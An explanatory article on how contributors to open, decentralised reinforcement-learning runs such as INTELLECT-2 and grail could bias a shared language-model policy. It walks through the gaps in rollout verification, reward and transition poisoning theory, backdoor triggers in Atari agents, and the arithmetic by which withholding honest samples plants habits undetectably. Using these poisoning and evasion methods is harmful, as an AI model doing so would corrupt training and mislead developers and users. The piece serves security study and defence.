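# How contributors can bias a shared reinforcement-learning policy through the rollouts they submit

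## How does an open reinforcement-learning run use rollouts from untrusted machines?

In reinforcement learning, a model makes an attempt, a scoring rule gives the attempt a reward, and the training procedure makes highly rewarded attempts more likely next time. Developers of large language models use it late in training, after a model has learned to predict text. They use it heavily for mathematics and programming, where software can check the answer. The model being trained is called the policy. It assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. A completion is the text of one answer to a prompt, and a rollout is that completion together with its reward and any accompanying data.

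Most developers generate rollouts on machines they control. A few accept rollouts from strangers, who generate them on their own graphics processors (GPUs) out of interest or for payment in a cryptocurrency token. These outside machines are called workers, or miners in token-paid networks. A validator checks the rollouts that workers submit, and a trainer uses rollouts to update the policy.

A worker in such a run sends text and a few numbers to the trainer, and never edits the shared model itself. The trainer uses this data to update the policy, so a contributor who chooses it carefully may be able to push the policy in a direction the organizers did not intend. How far a contributor can push it depends on the details of the training loop.

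### One step of INTELLECT-2

Prime Intellect, a company that builds tools for decentralised training, published the first large example in May 2025, in *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025). The company further trained QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on 285,000 problems, of which 259,000 were mathematics and the rest Python programming. It kept the trainer and the validators on trusted machines, while a permissionless pool of machines generated the rollouts. Anyone whose hardware passed an automatic check could join the pool.

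A step begins when the trainer publishes its current 62 gigabytes of weights through a set of relay servers, which took 14 minutes on average. Each worker checks a counter to find which step still lacks rollouts, loads the weights, and answers the prompts that a seeded rule assigns to it. A full step needed 16 responses to each of 256 prompts, or 4,096 rollouts.

INTELLECT-2 then scored each rollout with verifiable rewards, meaning that a rule gave 1 to a final answer that matched the reference or to code that passed every unit test, and 0 to anything else. Code that passed only some tests received no partial credit, because that would have encouraged the model to memorise the public tests. A second term subtracted 0.0003 for each token by which an answer missed the target length stated in the prompt, so a correct answer 1,000 tokens off its target scored 0.7. The workers computed these scores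 themselves, according to Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2*, the announcement that opened the run. They also ran the model's code on their own machines.

The worker then uploads a file of rollouts for the validators to check. If the file passes, the trainer may read it. If it fails, the network evicts the node that made it from the pool and slashes it (slashing usually means taking some of a participant's deposit). In the version of the run with short target lengths, the first files arrived about ten minutes after the broadcast, validation typically took less than a minute, and the trainer had a full batch after about 22 minutes. It then made eight updates of 512 rollouts each, which took about another 22 minutes, and published new weights.

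### From rewards to an update

The basic tool for turning scores into learning is the policy gradient. In words: raise the probability of every token in a completion that did better than expected, lower it in one that did worse, and do so in proportion to the surprise. For a prompt $q$ and a completion $o$ with tokens $o_1, o_2, \dots$, the direction of the update is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\hat{A}(q,o)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})\right]$$

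where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with weights $\theta$, and $\hat{A}$ is the advantage, the amount by which the completion beat or missed a baseline. The expectation runs over completions that the policy itself would write. That assumption is the weak point of an open run, since a stranger's machine does the writing.

Methods differ in where they get the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which INTELLECT-2 used in modified form, takes it from other answers to the same prompt. The $G$ completions for one prompt form a group, and the advantage of completion $i$ is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

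$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu_r}{\sigma_r}$$

In a group of 16 completions with four correct answers and no length penalty, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The advantages in a group always sum to zero, so each completion's advantage depends on the rewards of the others. The same advantage multiplies every token in the completion, whether or not that token helped make the answer correct. If all 16 completions get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. INTELLECT-2's trainer discarded such groups and kept requesting rollouts until it had a full batch with nonzero advantages.

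One more correction is necessary, because the policy that learns is no longer quite the policy that wrote the text. The version that generated a rollout is the behaviour policy, $\pi_b$. GRPO compares the two token by token with the importance ratio,

$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})}{\pi_b(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})}$$

and builds its clipped objective from one term per token:

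$$\ell_{i,t} = \min\left(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\right)$$

GRPO maximises the average of these terms, taken first within each completion and then across the group. INTELLECT-2 set $\varepsilon$ to 0.2, so a token in a good completion stops contributing to the gradient once it is 1.2 times as likely as it was under the behaviour policy, and a token in a bad completion stops once its ratio has fallen to 0.8.

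The clip doesn't limit the update when a token's advantage is negative and its ratio is already large. The minimum is then the unclipped term, so a ratio of 100 multiplies the update by 100. Jaghouar and colleagues traced much of the instability in their early training to such tokens, and they capped the ratio at 4 for negative advantages. They did this for stability, but the cap also matters for security in any run that lets workers report the probabilities in the ratio's denominator, though INTELLECT-2 recomputed those probabilities on its own cluster.

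### Why outsiders generate, and why their rollouts arrive late

Generating rollouts takes more compute than updating the policy, about 4.5 times as much in INTELLECT-2. The ratio tends to grow as problems get harder, because more groups of rollouts are useless for training and have to be replaced. Generation is also easy to divide among many machines. Workers don't need to communicate with one another, a slow machine doesn't delay the others, and running a model takes less memory than training it. Prime Intellect said that four RTX 3090s, which are consumer graphics cards, were enough to take part.

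Rollouts are also small. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) points out that machines sharing rollouts exchange only text, whereas machines splitting ordinary training must exchange data on the scale of the model itself. INTELLECT-2's workers sent back little data, but they had to download 62 gigabytes for each new version of the policy.

The download also makes rollouts lag behind the trainer's current weights. The trainer's GPUs would sit idle for most of the run if it waited for every worker to receive new weights and return rollouts, so it trains on rollouts from an earlier version in the meantime. In INTELLECT-2, the rollouts came from weights two or more steps old. Before the run, the team tested the effect of such a lag on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and found that rewards rose as fast with a four-step delay as with none. Those rollouts were stale but honest,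 so the test doesn't show how well the same procedure works when someone chooses rollouts to bias the policy.

### Who supplies the group

GRPO scores each completion relative to its group, so whoever supplies part of a group can affect the scores of all its completions. Blagoev and colleagues distinguish two ways of dividing the work. In the vertical arrangement, each worker supplies the whole group for its share of the prompts. In the horizontal one, every worker answers all the prompts and supplies part of each group. INTELLECT-2's batch size is 256 prompts with 16 completions each. If four workers split a batch of that size equally, each would write all 16 completions for 64 prompts in the vertical arrangement, or four completions for each of the 256 prompts in the horizontal one.

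A vertical worker writes all the completions that are compared for a prompt, so it controls both those that score above the mean and those that score below it. A horizontal worker's completions are compared with ones from other people's machines, which it cannot choose, but it contributes to every prompt in the batch.

INTELLECT-2 probably used the vertical arrangement, in which each worker holds the complete group of rollouts for a prompt. Its workers' files included advantages along with rewards, and a worker needs the complete group to compute an advantage. However, Blagoev and colleagues' definition of the vertical arrangement also has workers choose their own prompts, which INTELLECT-2 did not allow.

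A larger difference between the two designs is that the experiments in *Hail to the Thief* have no central trainer. Every node collects everyone's completions, scores them itself and updates its own copy of the model. An attacker there gains nothing by lying about a reward, because the other nodes don't rely on the rewards it reports, but its text reaches their models without passing through a trusted party. Findings from one design apply to the other only where both share the relevant mechanism, such as the arithmetic applied to each group of completions.

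### What a TOPLOC proof covers

An untrusted contributor asked to run a model with 32 billion parameters has an incentive to run a smaller one. INTELLECT-2's main defence was TOPLOC, a method that Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) designed to show which model processed a text.

At every token, a language model computes a long vector of numbers, the hidden state, before it assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. These vectors differ sharply between models. A validator cannot require an exact match, though, because GPUs round and order their sums differently, which causes slight differences even between two honest runs of the same model. Ong and colleagues observed that the largest entries are the most stable. Their method takes the 128 largest entries from the final layer once every 32 tokens and encodes their positions and values together as a polynomial. The proof takes 258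 bytes per 32 tokens, or about 80 kilobytes for an answer of 10,000 tokens.

To check a proof, the validator feeds the finished text to its own copy of the model. Checking can be up to a hundred times faster than generating, because the validator processes all the tokens in one pass, while the worker had to produce them one at a time. The validator then counts how many of the 128 values differ in their exponent, or rough magnitude, and rejects the proof if more than 38 do. It also sets limits on finer differences. In tests, honest runs across different GPUs and software produced at most 28 mismatches, while adding a short hidden instruction to the prompt produced at least 67 and using a different model produced at least 125. Validators can save more work by checking only a random sample of the files, as INTELLECT-2's did, on the reasoning that workers who can't tell which files will be checked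 have to be honest in all of them.

The proof shows that the named model, given this prompt and this text, produces these hidden states, but not that the model wrote the text. Ong and colleagues give the example of a provider who lets a cheaper model choose the tokens, then runs the result once through the named model to collect the hidden states. The resulting proof is valid, and by the same logic a proof for text that a person typed by hand would also be valid. In the notation above, the validator can confirm that the hidden states belong to $\pi_b$ and $o$, but the policy gradient requires $o$ to be a random draw from $\pi_b$.

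INTELLECT-2 added two checks on the tokens. The first required an answer to reach the maximum length or end with an end-of-text token to which the model assigned a probability above 0.1, so that workers could not save effort by stopping early. The second examined the probabilities the model assigned to all the tokens, because text from a smaller model contains an unusual number of tokens that the larger model rates as very unlikely. Both checks catch text that the policy would rarely write, but they cannot detect when a worker selects, for its own reasons, text that the policy could plausibly have written.

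Ong and colleagues also expect slight updates to a model's weights to be much harder to detect than a swap of models, and their experiments compared models of different families and sizes. Successive versions of a policy in a reinforcement-learning run are very similar, so a worker who skipped a download and kept using the previous step's weights might be hard to catch, though this seems to be an open question.

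### Open runs since INTELLECT-2

The clearest successor is grail, a system that ran on Bittensor, a cryptocurrency network whose participants earn tokens for computing work. Templar Research's *grail-v0* describes a design close to Prime Intellect's, with a central trainer and outside miners, and reports a run that raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a standard mathematics test from 12.7 to 47.6 per cent. The most important difference is that INTELLECT-2 trained only on files that its validators had accepted, while grail's trainer learns from each window of rollouts (about six minutes' worth) as the validators check it, relying on each miner's record in earlier windows. A trusted miner who turns dishonest can therefore influence one window of training before being banned. Templar Research reports that this did not destabilise learning, but stable learning does not rule out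 an attack by a miner who wants the model to train normally and pick up one extra habit.

It is unclear whether grail still takes outside rollouts in late 2026. Covenant AI, the company behind grail, announced in April 2026 that it was leaving Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* reports that Covenant AI's founder alleged that one person controlled the network. MyToken's *Covenant AI Leaves Bittensor and the Ecosystem Takes a Hit* reports that the token tied to grail lost 68 per cent of its value on the news.

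Gensyn, which employs two of *Hail to the Thief*'s three authors, ran a public network in which each participant trained a local model and traded answers and critiques with others. Gensyn's documentation page, *RL Swarm (Paused)*, lists no official swarms in operation, though participants can still join or set up swarms of their own.

For INTELLECT-3, a model with more than 100 billion parameters, Prime Intellect ran the reinforcement learning on 512 Nvidia H200 GPUs instead of an open pool. It kept the asynchronous design, in which rollouts are always a few steps old. Open participation has meanwhile advanced in pre-training, which involves no rollouts. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports a model with 72 billion parameters that untrusted peers pre-trained on ordinary text over the internet.

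None of these projects is known to be running a large official pool for outside rollouts in late 2026, and most of the practical evidence comes from INTELLECT-2 and grail. Both teams published their code, so anyone can still use the design.

### What a worker controls, and what it may want

Five things may lie in a worker's hands. The two documented systems guard them unevenly.

| What a worker may control | Guard in INTELLECT-2 | Guard in grail |
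|---|---|---|
| Which prompts it answers | Validators reproduce the seeded assignment | Validators compare the prompt with the assigned one |
| What text it submits as a completion | TOPLOC proof, rule on endings, pattern of token probabilities | Similar proof on hidden states, rule on endings, pattern of token probabilities |
| Which of its samples it sends | None among the listed checks | None among the listed checks |
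| What rewards and probabilities it reports | Rewards must fall within set bounds; trainer computes probabilities itself | Validators recompute both on the rollouts they sample |
| How many identities it runs | Each node registers an address; a rejected file means eviction | Scoring rule that favours one large miner over several small ones |

The gap in the third row exists because a valid rollout contains no trace of the other rollouts that the worker generated and deleted. In selective submission, a worker generates more rollouts than it sends and chooses which ones to submit. Every rollout it submits can therefore be a genuine sample with a genuine proof. The fourth row shows a difference in strictness. A bounds check alone would pass a wrong answer that a worker had marked as correct, since 1 is a legitimate reward. Recomputing the score catches the false mark, and it takes little compute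 when the reward is verifiable.

A contributor's influence depends more on its share of the rollouts than on how many identities it has. Blagoev and colleagues note that two dishonest nodes out of eight have the same effect as one out of four, because the models learn from the pooled completions and only the dishonest share of the pool matters. That share depends on how fast a contributor produces rollouts. A miner running grail's standard software on a single A100 GPU produced about 128 rollouts per window, while the fastest miner on the network produced more than 7,000, so one well-equipped party could fill a large part of a batch with a single identity. Extra accounts that pose as separate workers, called Sybil identities, are useful mainly for other purposes, such as returning after an eviction or exploiting a pay rule.

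Workers may break the rules for different reasons. Some want to earn more for less work, so they run a smaller model, cut answers short or look for easy prompts, and do not care what the policy learns as a result. Spot checks and eviction are well suited to deterring these workers, because they would lose future income if caught.

Someone who wants to degrade the model, such as a competitor, may be willing to be evicted. But crude sabotage lowers rewards, which is the first thing a trainer watches for. Someone who wants to plant a behaviour avoids that problem. Blagoev and colleagues define their attacker as one who tries to teach the model something its users would not want while leaving its performance on the reward function intact. The training curves then look healthy, and so does the finished model on the tasks it trained for.

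Contributors can bias the policy without aiming to, though. Templar Research found miners who altered the first few tokens of their completions to insert the answer early, and its post describes this as one of two attacks that the proof on hidden states failed to stop. The miners were presumably trying to earn crypto tokens, but the policy's answers became much shorter as a result, because a completion that starts with the answer doesn't need the reasoning that leads to it.

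## What did earlier research on poisoning reinforcement learning establish?

Poisoning means altering training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. A test-time attack instead feeds misleading inputs to a finished policy without changing the policy. Most of the theory of poisoning reinforcement learning dates from 2019 to 2022, several years before INTELLECT-2. The experiments in this research used small games and simulated machines, not language models, so the research is best read as theory and history.

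The papers model reinforcement learning as a Markov decision process, in which a learner in some state takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The transitions are the probabilities of reaching each new state, given the current state and the action. An attacker picks a target policy, which is the action the attacker wants the learner to take in each state, and can then get the learner to adopt it by changing either the rewards or the transitions.

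### Changing the rewards

Suppose a learner chooses between action A, with a true value of 1.0, and action B, with a true value of 0.6, and the episode then ends. An attacker wants the learner to prefer B by a margin of 0.1. B starts 0.4 behind and must end 0.1 ahead, so the changes to the two values must total 0.5. If the attacker wants to minimize the sum of the squared changes, the best plan is to split the shift evenly, lowering A by 0.25 to 0.75 and raising B by 0.25 to 0.85. The sum is then 0.125, compared with 0.25 if the whole shift is put on one action.

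With many states the attacker also has to account for what each action leads to. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, wrote this down as an optimisation problem. Their learner trains once on a fixed batch of records, from which it estimates the rewards and transitions and then computes the best policy. The attacker can read the whole batch, knows the learner's algorithm and may rewrite any reward, but leaves the recorded states and actions alone. The problem is to find

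$$\min_{r}\ \lVert r-r^0\rVert \quad\text{subject to}\quad Q(s,\pi^\dagger(s)) \ \ge\ Q(s,a)+m \quad\text{for all } s \text{ and all } a\neq\pi^\dagger(s)$$

where $r^0$ holds the original rewards, $r$ the poisoned ones, $\pi^\dagger$ is the target policy and $m$ is the margin. $Q(s,a)$ is the long-run value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the target policy from then on, as the learner would compute it from the poisoned records:

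$$Q(s,a)=\bar r_{s,a}+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V^\dagger(s_{\text{next}})\right]$$

Here $\bar r_{s,a}$ is the average recorded reward for that action in that state, and $V^\dagger$ is the value of taking the target action in the next state, averaged over the estimated transition probabilities. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

This problem is convex, so standard software can find the attack that changes the rewards least. Ma and colleagues also proved, with a crude construction, that it has a solution for every target policy. The attacker sets the reward of each target action to $(1-\gamma)m$ and of every other action to $-\gamma m$. Each target action then has a long-run value of $m$, and every other action has a value of zero. An attacker who can set the rewards freely can therefore make the learner adopt any target policy, and the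 only question is how much the rewards must change.

How much the attacker must change the rewards depends on how bad the target policy is. Let $D$ be the largest amount by which a target action falls short of the best alternative in any state, plus the margin. If the attacker minimises the largest change to any single reward, that change lies between $\tfrac12(1-\gamma)D$ and $\tfrac12(1+\gamma)D$. In the two-action example, $D$ is 0.5. The example has no later steps, so $\gamma$ is zero and both bounds equal 0.25.

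The attacks in these experiments made only small changes to the rewards. In a simulated vehicle task with 400 records, the attack made the learner steer to a different destination by changing the list of rewards by a Euclidean length of 0.73, compared with 112.94 for the original list. A version that minimised the sum of absolute changes altered only 10 of the 400 rewards. In a grid maze, raising one reward at the goal by 3.27 made early arrival so valuable that the learner took a shortcut through two cells that carried penalties of 10 each.

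### Changing where actions lead

*Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) added attacks on the transitions. The attacker knows the true environment completely but doesn't know which algorithm the learner uses. To steer the learner away from an action, the attacker makes that action lead more often to the state with the worst prospects, without changing the action's reward.

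Changing transitions is harder than changing rewards, and sometimes impossible. If every state gives the same reward, changing the transitions cannot make one action better than another. In a simulated chain of four states with two actions, the attack on transitions became infeasible once the required margin exceeded 0.85. Attacks on rewards remained feasible at every margin, though larger margins required larger changes.

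Rakhsha and colleagues also studied a learner that trains while it acts, as a language model does in reinforcement learning. Against such a learner, the attacker does best to interfere only with unwanted actions. In the two-action example, the attacker leaves B's reward at 0.6 and lowers A's to 0.5. It has to alter the reward whenever the learner tries A, which happens less and less often. For any learner whose average shortfall from the best policy shrinks to zero, they proved that the average change the attacker has to make also shrinks to zero. The even split requires a smaller one-off change, but in this setting the attacker would have to keep inflating B's reward at every step.

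*Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and Devidze, 2020), a follow-up, considers an attacker who can manipulate both rewards and transitions. It again concludes that the attacker can easily teach any target policy under mild conditions.

### How small a change can work

An attacker who wants to stay hidden may have to keep every change small. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) studies attacks that can change each reward by at most $\Delta$. The learner uses Q-learning, keeping a table of estimated values and updating one entry after each step. The attacker knows the environment and can always see the table.

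*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* derives four thresholds for how much an attacker can change the reward at each step. Below $\Delta_1$, the learner eventually finds the best policy whatever the attacker does. Below $\Delta_2$, the attacker cannot keep the target policy in place, although the learner may not settle on the best policy either. Above $\Delta_3$, the attacker can succeed with a fixed rule that assigns a reward change to each state and action. Above $\Delta_4$, an adaptive attack, which reacts to the learner's current Q-table, is guaranteed to succeed much faster if the attacker cares about only a few states. The paper calculates these thresholds for a chain of five states, where each move had a reward of −0.1, reaching the goal had a reward of 1, and the attacker wanted the learner to walk into a wall at one end. The four values were 0.0069, 0.0069,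 0.132 and 1.

The distance between $\Delta_2$ and $\Delta_3$ comes from the discount factor. If $g$ is the largest gap in value that the attacker has to reverse, then

$$\Delta_2=\tfrac12(1-\gamma)\,g \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta_3=\tfrac12(1+\gamma)\,g$$

With $\gamma$ at 0.9, as in the experiments, the upper threshold is 19 times the lower one. A small change to the reward at every step adds up over the future and can move a long-run value by up to ten times its size. The lower threshold assumes that the attacker gets this full effect, which may not be possible. The guarantees don't cover limits between the two thresholds, but attacks succeeded in the experiments at a limit of 0.1. In the two-action example nothing accumulates, so both thresholds are 0.2, half the gap between A and B.

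Adapting to the learner helped a great deal when the limit was high. The learner disagreed with the target for an average of 9,430 steps out of 100,000 under the fixed rule, with a limit of 0.2, and for 30.4 under the adaptive attack, with a limit of 1. This comparison overstates the benefit of adapting because the limits differed. At a limit of 0.1, the best adaptive attacks did no better than the best fixed ones. With a limit of 2 for both, the number of steps of disagreement grew roughly exponentially with the length of the chain under the best fixed attack, but linearly under the adaptive ones.

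Zhang and colleagues use the thresholds to suggest a defence, which is designing rewards so that good and bad actions are far apart in value. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) examines the exact conditions for poisoning in linear Markov decision processes, which have more structure than a general table of states.

### Tampering with trajectories before an update

These attackers all know the environment, which is rarely realistic outside toy problems. Sun, Huo and Huang (2020) removed that assumption in *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* and attacked policy-gradient learners, the family that includes GRPO. Their attacker is the closest of the early ones to a worker who submits rollouts. It sees the trajectories the learner has just collected and can alter the recorded states, actions or rewards before the learner uses them. It can interfere in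 only a limited number of iterations, and the total change it can make in each is also limited.

The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker uses the clean trajectories to train its own estimate of how good each state is.
2. It searches for the alteration that would most reduce the reward of the next policy, or bring that policy closest to a target.
3. It simulates the learner's update with and without the alteration, and measures how far apart the two resulting policies are.
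4. It sends the altered data only if this distance ranks high among those it has seen so far, and otherwise passes on the clean data.

The last step saves the budget for moments when the learner's policy is easy to change. Sun and colleagues tested the method on four algorithms, including PPO, from which GRPO takes its clipped objective, and on five standard tasks ranging from balancing a pole to making a simulated animal run. The method reduced rewards more than random tampering did. On two of the tasks, it also taught the learner to go right regardless of the situation. It still worked, though less well, when the attacker could not see the learner's policy and had to train an imitation of it.

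Random tampering often did little damage, and in some runs the learner ended up performing better than with clean data. Data that looks harmful may not be, because a bad action can lead to a state that offers more future reward. An attacker therefore can't rely on random tampering to ruin a shared policy.

The attacker in that imitation test still knew which algorithm the learner used. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zeng and Singh, 2022) describes attacks that require no knowledge of either the algorithm or the environment's transitions. They corrupt the rewards in a small fraction of training steps and cause the learner to adopt a low-performing policy. The paper reports success against several algorithms, again including PPO, on control tasks.

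### Triggers in Atari games

A backdoor is an unwanted behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the input. In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) presented what they believed to be the first backdoor attacks on deep reinforcement learning. They tested the attacks on six Atari games, using a small patch in the corner of the screen as the trigger.

The strong attacker controls states, actions and rewards. It stamps the patch on a few frames at regular intervals during training. It forces the target action and sets the reward to +1 on half of these frames, and forces a different action and sets the reward to −1 on the other half. The negative examples are necessary because the algorithm, like GRPO, learns from advantages. If every stamped frame led to a high reward, the learner would assign a high value to the stamped frames themselves, and the target action would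 have no advantage over the others. A weaker attacker can't force actions, so it sets the reward to +1 when the learner takes the target action on a stamped frame and −1 when it takes any other.

Stamping 20,000 of 80 million training frames, or 0.025 per cent, was enough for both kinds of attacker to plant a target action. The resulting models chose that action 99 to 100 per cent of the time when the patch was present. The effect on play in Breakout was large:

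| Model | Average frames until a lost life, with patch | Average frames until a lost life, without patch |
|---|---|---|
| Strong attacker, target action | 24 | 660 |
| Weak attacker, target action | 26 | 621 |
| Attacker who rewards random actions | 20 | 741 |
| Ordinary training | 723 | 613 |

Without the patch, the differences between models were small compared with the variation between trials, which was several hundred frames. A buyer who tested the poisoned models on normal play would have had no reason to reject them.

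Kiourti and colleagues then tried defences from image classification. One looks for an unusual cluster in the network's internal activity on the training data. It failed, apparently because there were too few poisoned frames to form a cluster. Another, Neural Cleanse, reconstructs possible triggers from the trained model. It recovered something close to the real patch when the attack had a single target action, but not when the attack had trained the model to act randomly.

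Research on such attacks has continued, for example in *SleeperNets* (2024), which presents backdoor poisoning attacks on reinforcement-learning agents that it describes as universal.

### What carries over to language models

For a language model, the state is the prompt and the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. An attacker can't change that transition rule, so attacks on transitions have no direct counterpart when a model answers a question in one uninterrupted response. They may have one when the model calls tools or talks to a user partway through an answer. Whoever runs the tool then writes part of the next state, and in an open run that could be the worker. Rakhsha and colleagues named conversational agents, whose state is the conversation history, as a case where changing transitions is more natural than changing rewards.

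Of these assumptions, the attacker's free choice of reward fails most clearly. In Zhang and colleagues' opening example, a chatbot learns from its users' reactions, and a hostile user sets the reward by answering angrily. With a verifiable reward, a validator can recompute the score from the text. If the score can only be 0 or 1, an attacker also can't make the small, stealthy changes that the thresholds describe, because any false score is off by a full point. However, a worker can still withhold some of the samples, which can act as a disguised change of reward.

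Recomputing also protects only differences that affect the reward. Suppose A and B are two correct answers to the same problem, and B contains a habit that the attacker wants to spread. Both have a reward of 1.0, so the gap is zero, and the attacker in the two-action example would need to shift each value by only 0.05 to get the margin of 0.1. The defence that Zhang and colleagues suggest, large gaps between right and wrong answers, doesn't help here because both answers are right. In theory, then, the easiest habits to teach are those that don't affect the reward. GRPO applies the same advantage to a whole completion, which therefore behaves much like a single action, so this one-step example is probably a better guide than the five-state chain.

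A worker whose rewards are recomputed cannot set them, but still influences the actions and the visited states by supplying every token after the assigned prompt, within what the plausibility checks allow. Attackers in the game experiments had different powers. The weak attacker in *TrojDRL* could set states and rewards but not actions. Sun and colleagues tested changes to actions alone, but their attacker edited the record of the learner's actions and left the original rewards in place, so the rewards no longer matched the recorded actions. A validator who scores the submitted text would remove that mismatch.

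A worker knows more about the learner than most of these attackers do, because the trainer publishes the policy's weights and often the training code. But it sees only its own rollouts, while Sun and colleagues' attacker sees everything the learner is about to train on and can simulate the next update exactly when it also knows the policy. Other people's data also dilutes whatever a worker sends.

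The size of the action space undermines the guarantees. Ma and colleagues' proof requires every pair of state and action to appear in the data at least once, and Zhang and colleagues' analysis requires the learner to keep returning to all of them. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ possible texts of just ten tokens, so almost all of them never appear in training. The effect of a poisoned completion on the policy therefore depends on how the network generalises from it to other texts, which none of the theorems covers. The Atari results suggest that a neural network can learn a behaviour from very few poisoned examples. However, Breakout has only four actions, and the strong attacker could force any of them, while a worker can safely submit only text that the policy is already reasonably likely to produce.

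## Can a worker steer the policy by choosing which honest samples to send?

A worker can steer the policy by choosing which samples to send, even when every completion, probability and reward it sends is genuine. The policy gradient is an average over random draws from the policy, and a worker who withholds some of its draws changes that average. Simple arithmetic gives the direction of the bias, but its size in a real run is much less clear because nobody appears to have published a test of such an attack on a shared language model.

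### How withholding reshapes the reward

Suppose a worker draws completions honestly and sends completion $o$ with probability $s(o)$. That probability can depend on anything the worker sees, such as the length, the reward or a turn of phrase. Let $Z$ be the share of its draws that it sends overall. For a given prompt, a completion then reaches the trainer with probability $\pi(o)s(o)/Z$ instead of $\pi(o)$, and the expected update is

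$$g=\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi}\left[\frac{s(o)}{Z}\,\bigl(r(o)-b\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o)\right]$$

where $r$ is the reward and $b$ the baseline. An honest worker would cause exactly this update if each completion had a reward of $s(o)(r(o)-b)/Z$ and there were no baseline. Withholding therefore acts on the policy like reward poisoning, although nobody has changed a reward. If $s$ is the same for every completion, for example because a machine crashes at random, then $s/Z$ equals 1 and the update is unbiased.

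The baseline normally has no effect on the average update, because the probabilities of all completions always sum to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi}\left[b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o)\right]=b\,\nabla_\theta\sum_o\pi_\theta(o)=b\,\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

With selection, each term in the sum is weighted by $s(o)/Z$, and the sum becomes $b\,\nabla_\theta\log Z$, which is usually not zero. Because the trainer subtracts the baseline term, it pushes the policy away from the samples the worker prefers to send. The reward term pushes the policy towards the correct samples among those sent, and the two terms don't cancel.

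The importance ratio can't correct for this selection, because it accounts only for changes in the policy since the text was written. The trainer would also have to divide by $s(o)$, which only the worker knows.

### Two styles of correct answer

Suppose the policy answers a problem correctly in style A with probability 0.3, correctly in style B with probability 0.3, and wrongly with probability 0.4. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong answer gets 0. The advantage here is the reward minus the mean reward, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, to keep the arithmetic simple. The push on each kind of answer is its share of the rollouts multiplied by its advantage.

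| Kind of answer | Share, honest | Push, honest | Share, half of B withheld | Push, half of B withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, style A | 0.300 | +0.120 | 0.353 | +0.166 |
| Correct, style B | 0.300 | +0.120 | 0.176 | +0.083 |
| Wrong | 0.400 | −0.240 | 0.471 | −0.249 |

When a worker submits all of its honest rollouts, training reinforces answer styles A and B equally, so on average the balance between them does not change. If the worker withholds half of the B answers, the trainer reinforces A twice as much as B.

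The withholding lowers the worker's success rate from 60 to 53 per cent, which a validator might notice. The worker can hide this by also withholding a quarter of its wrong answers, which restores the rate to 60 per cent. The pushes on A and B are then 0.16 and 0.08. The worker now discards a quarter of all its draws, so it has to generate a third more to send the same number of rollouts.

With rewards of 0 and 1, a correct answer can never score below the mean, so dropping correct B answers only slows B's rise relative to A. Dropping wrong A answers can make the trainer discourage B. Suppose that correct answers in each style make up 30% of all samples and wrong answers in each style make up 20%. If the worker sends every sample, the pushes on each style's right and wrong answers cancel. If the worker withholds half of the wrong A answers, the net push becomes +0.037 for A and −0.037 for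 B, even though the two styles are equally accurate. Adding the pushes together assumes that the network treats style as one feature shared by right and wrong answers, which seems plausible for a formatting habit.

Other workers' rollouts dilute the effect. If the selective worker supplies 10 per cent of the rollouts and the trainer scores its groups separately, the average pushes on A and B are about 0.125 and 0.116, so A gets about 7 per cent more. The gap is small, but it favours A at every step. In a batch of 4,096 rollouts, chance alone would typically separate the two pushes by about 0.005, compared with a bias of 0.008. Over 100 steps, the bias adds up to about 0.83 and the random part to only about 0.05. These figures are only a guide to scale because they assume the policy's probabilities stay fixed.

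As the probabilities change, honest workers begin to help the attacker. Once A has risen to 0.33 and B has fallen to 0.27, honest rollouts alone give A an upward push of 0.132 and B a push of 0.108, because the more common correct answer appears more often in the batch. The process stops when nearly all answers are correct, because the advantages are then close to zero.

Selection can only amplify behavior that the policy already produces, and only by a limited factor. A worker who sends one in every $n$ draws can make a completion at most $n$ times as common as it would be in honest data. If a behavior appears in one answer out of 1,000, the worker needs about 1,000 draws for each rollout that contains it.

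### Choosing prompts, redrawing and dropping

A worker that chooses its prompts changes how much each prompt counts, though the update for each prompt stays unbiased. For instance, the worker could favour problems with short solutions, so that the policy trains mostly on short answers.

A worker who redraws generates new completions for the same prompt until one suits it. The formula above covers this case, with $s$ as the rule for accepting a draw. The submission still has the right number of completions, so counting them does not detect the redrawing.

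A worker that drops finished completions without replacing them sends too few, and a trainer who knows how many to expect can detect the shortfall. Dropping also gives less weight to the prompts that lose more completions.

### Selection by accident

Selection can happen unintentionally. If style B is slower and more careful, and half of the B answers miss a deadline, the pushes are the same as in the table.

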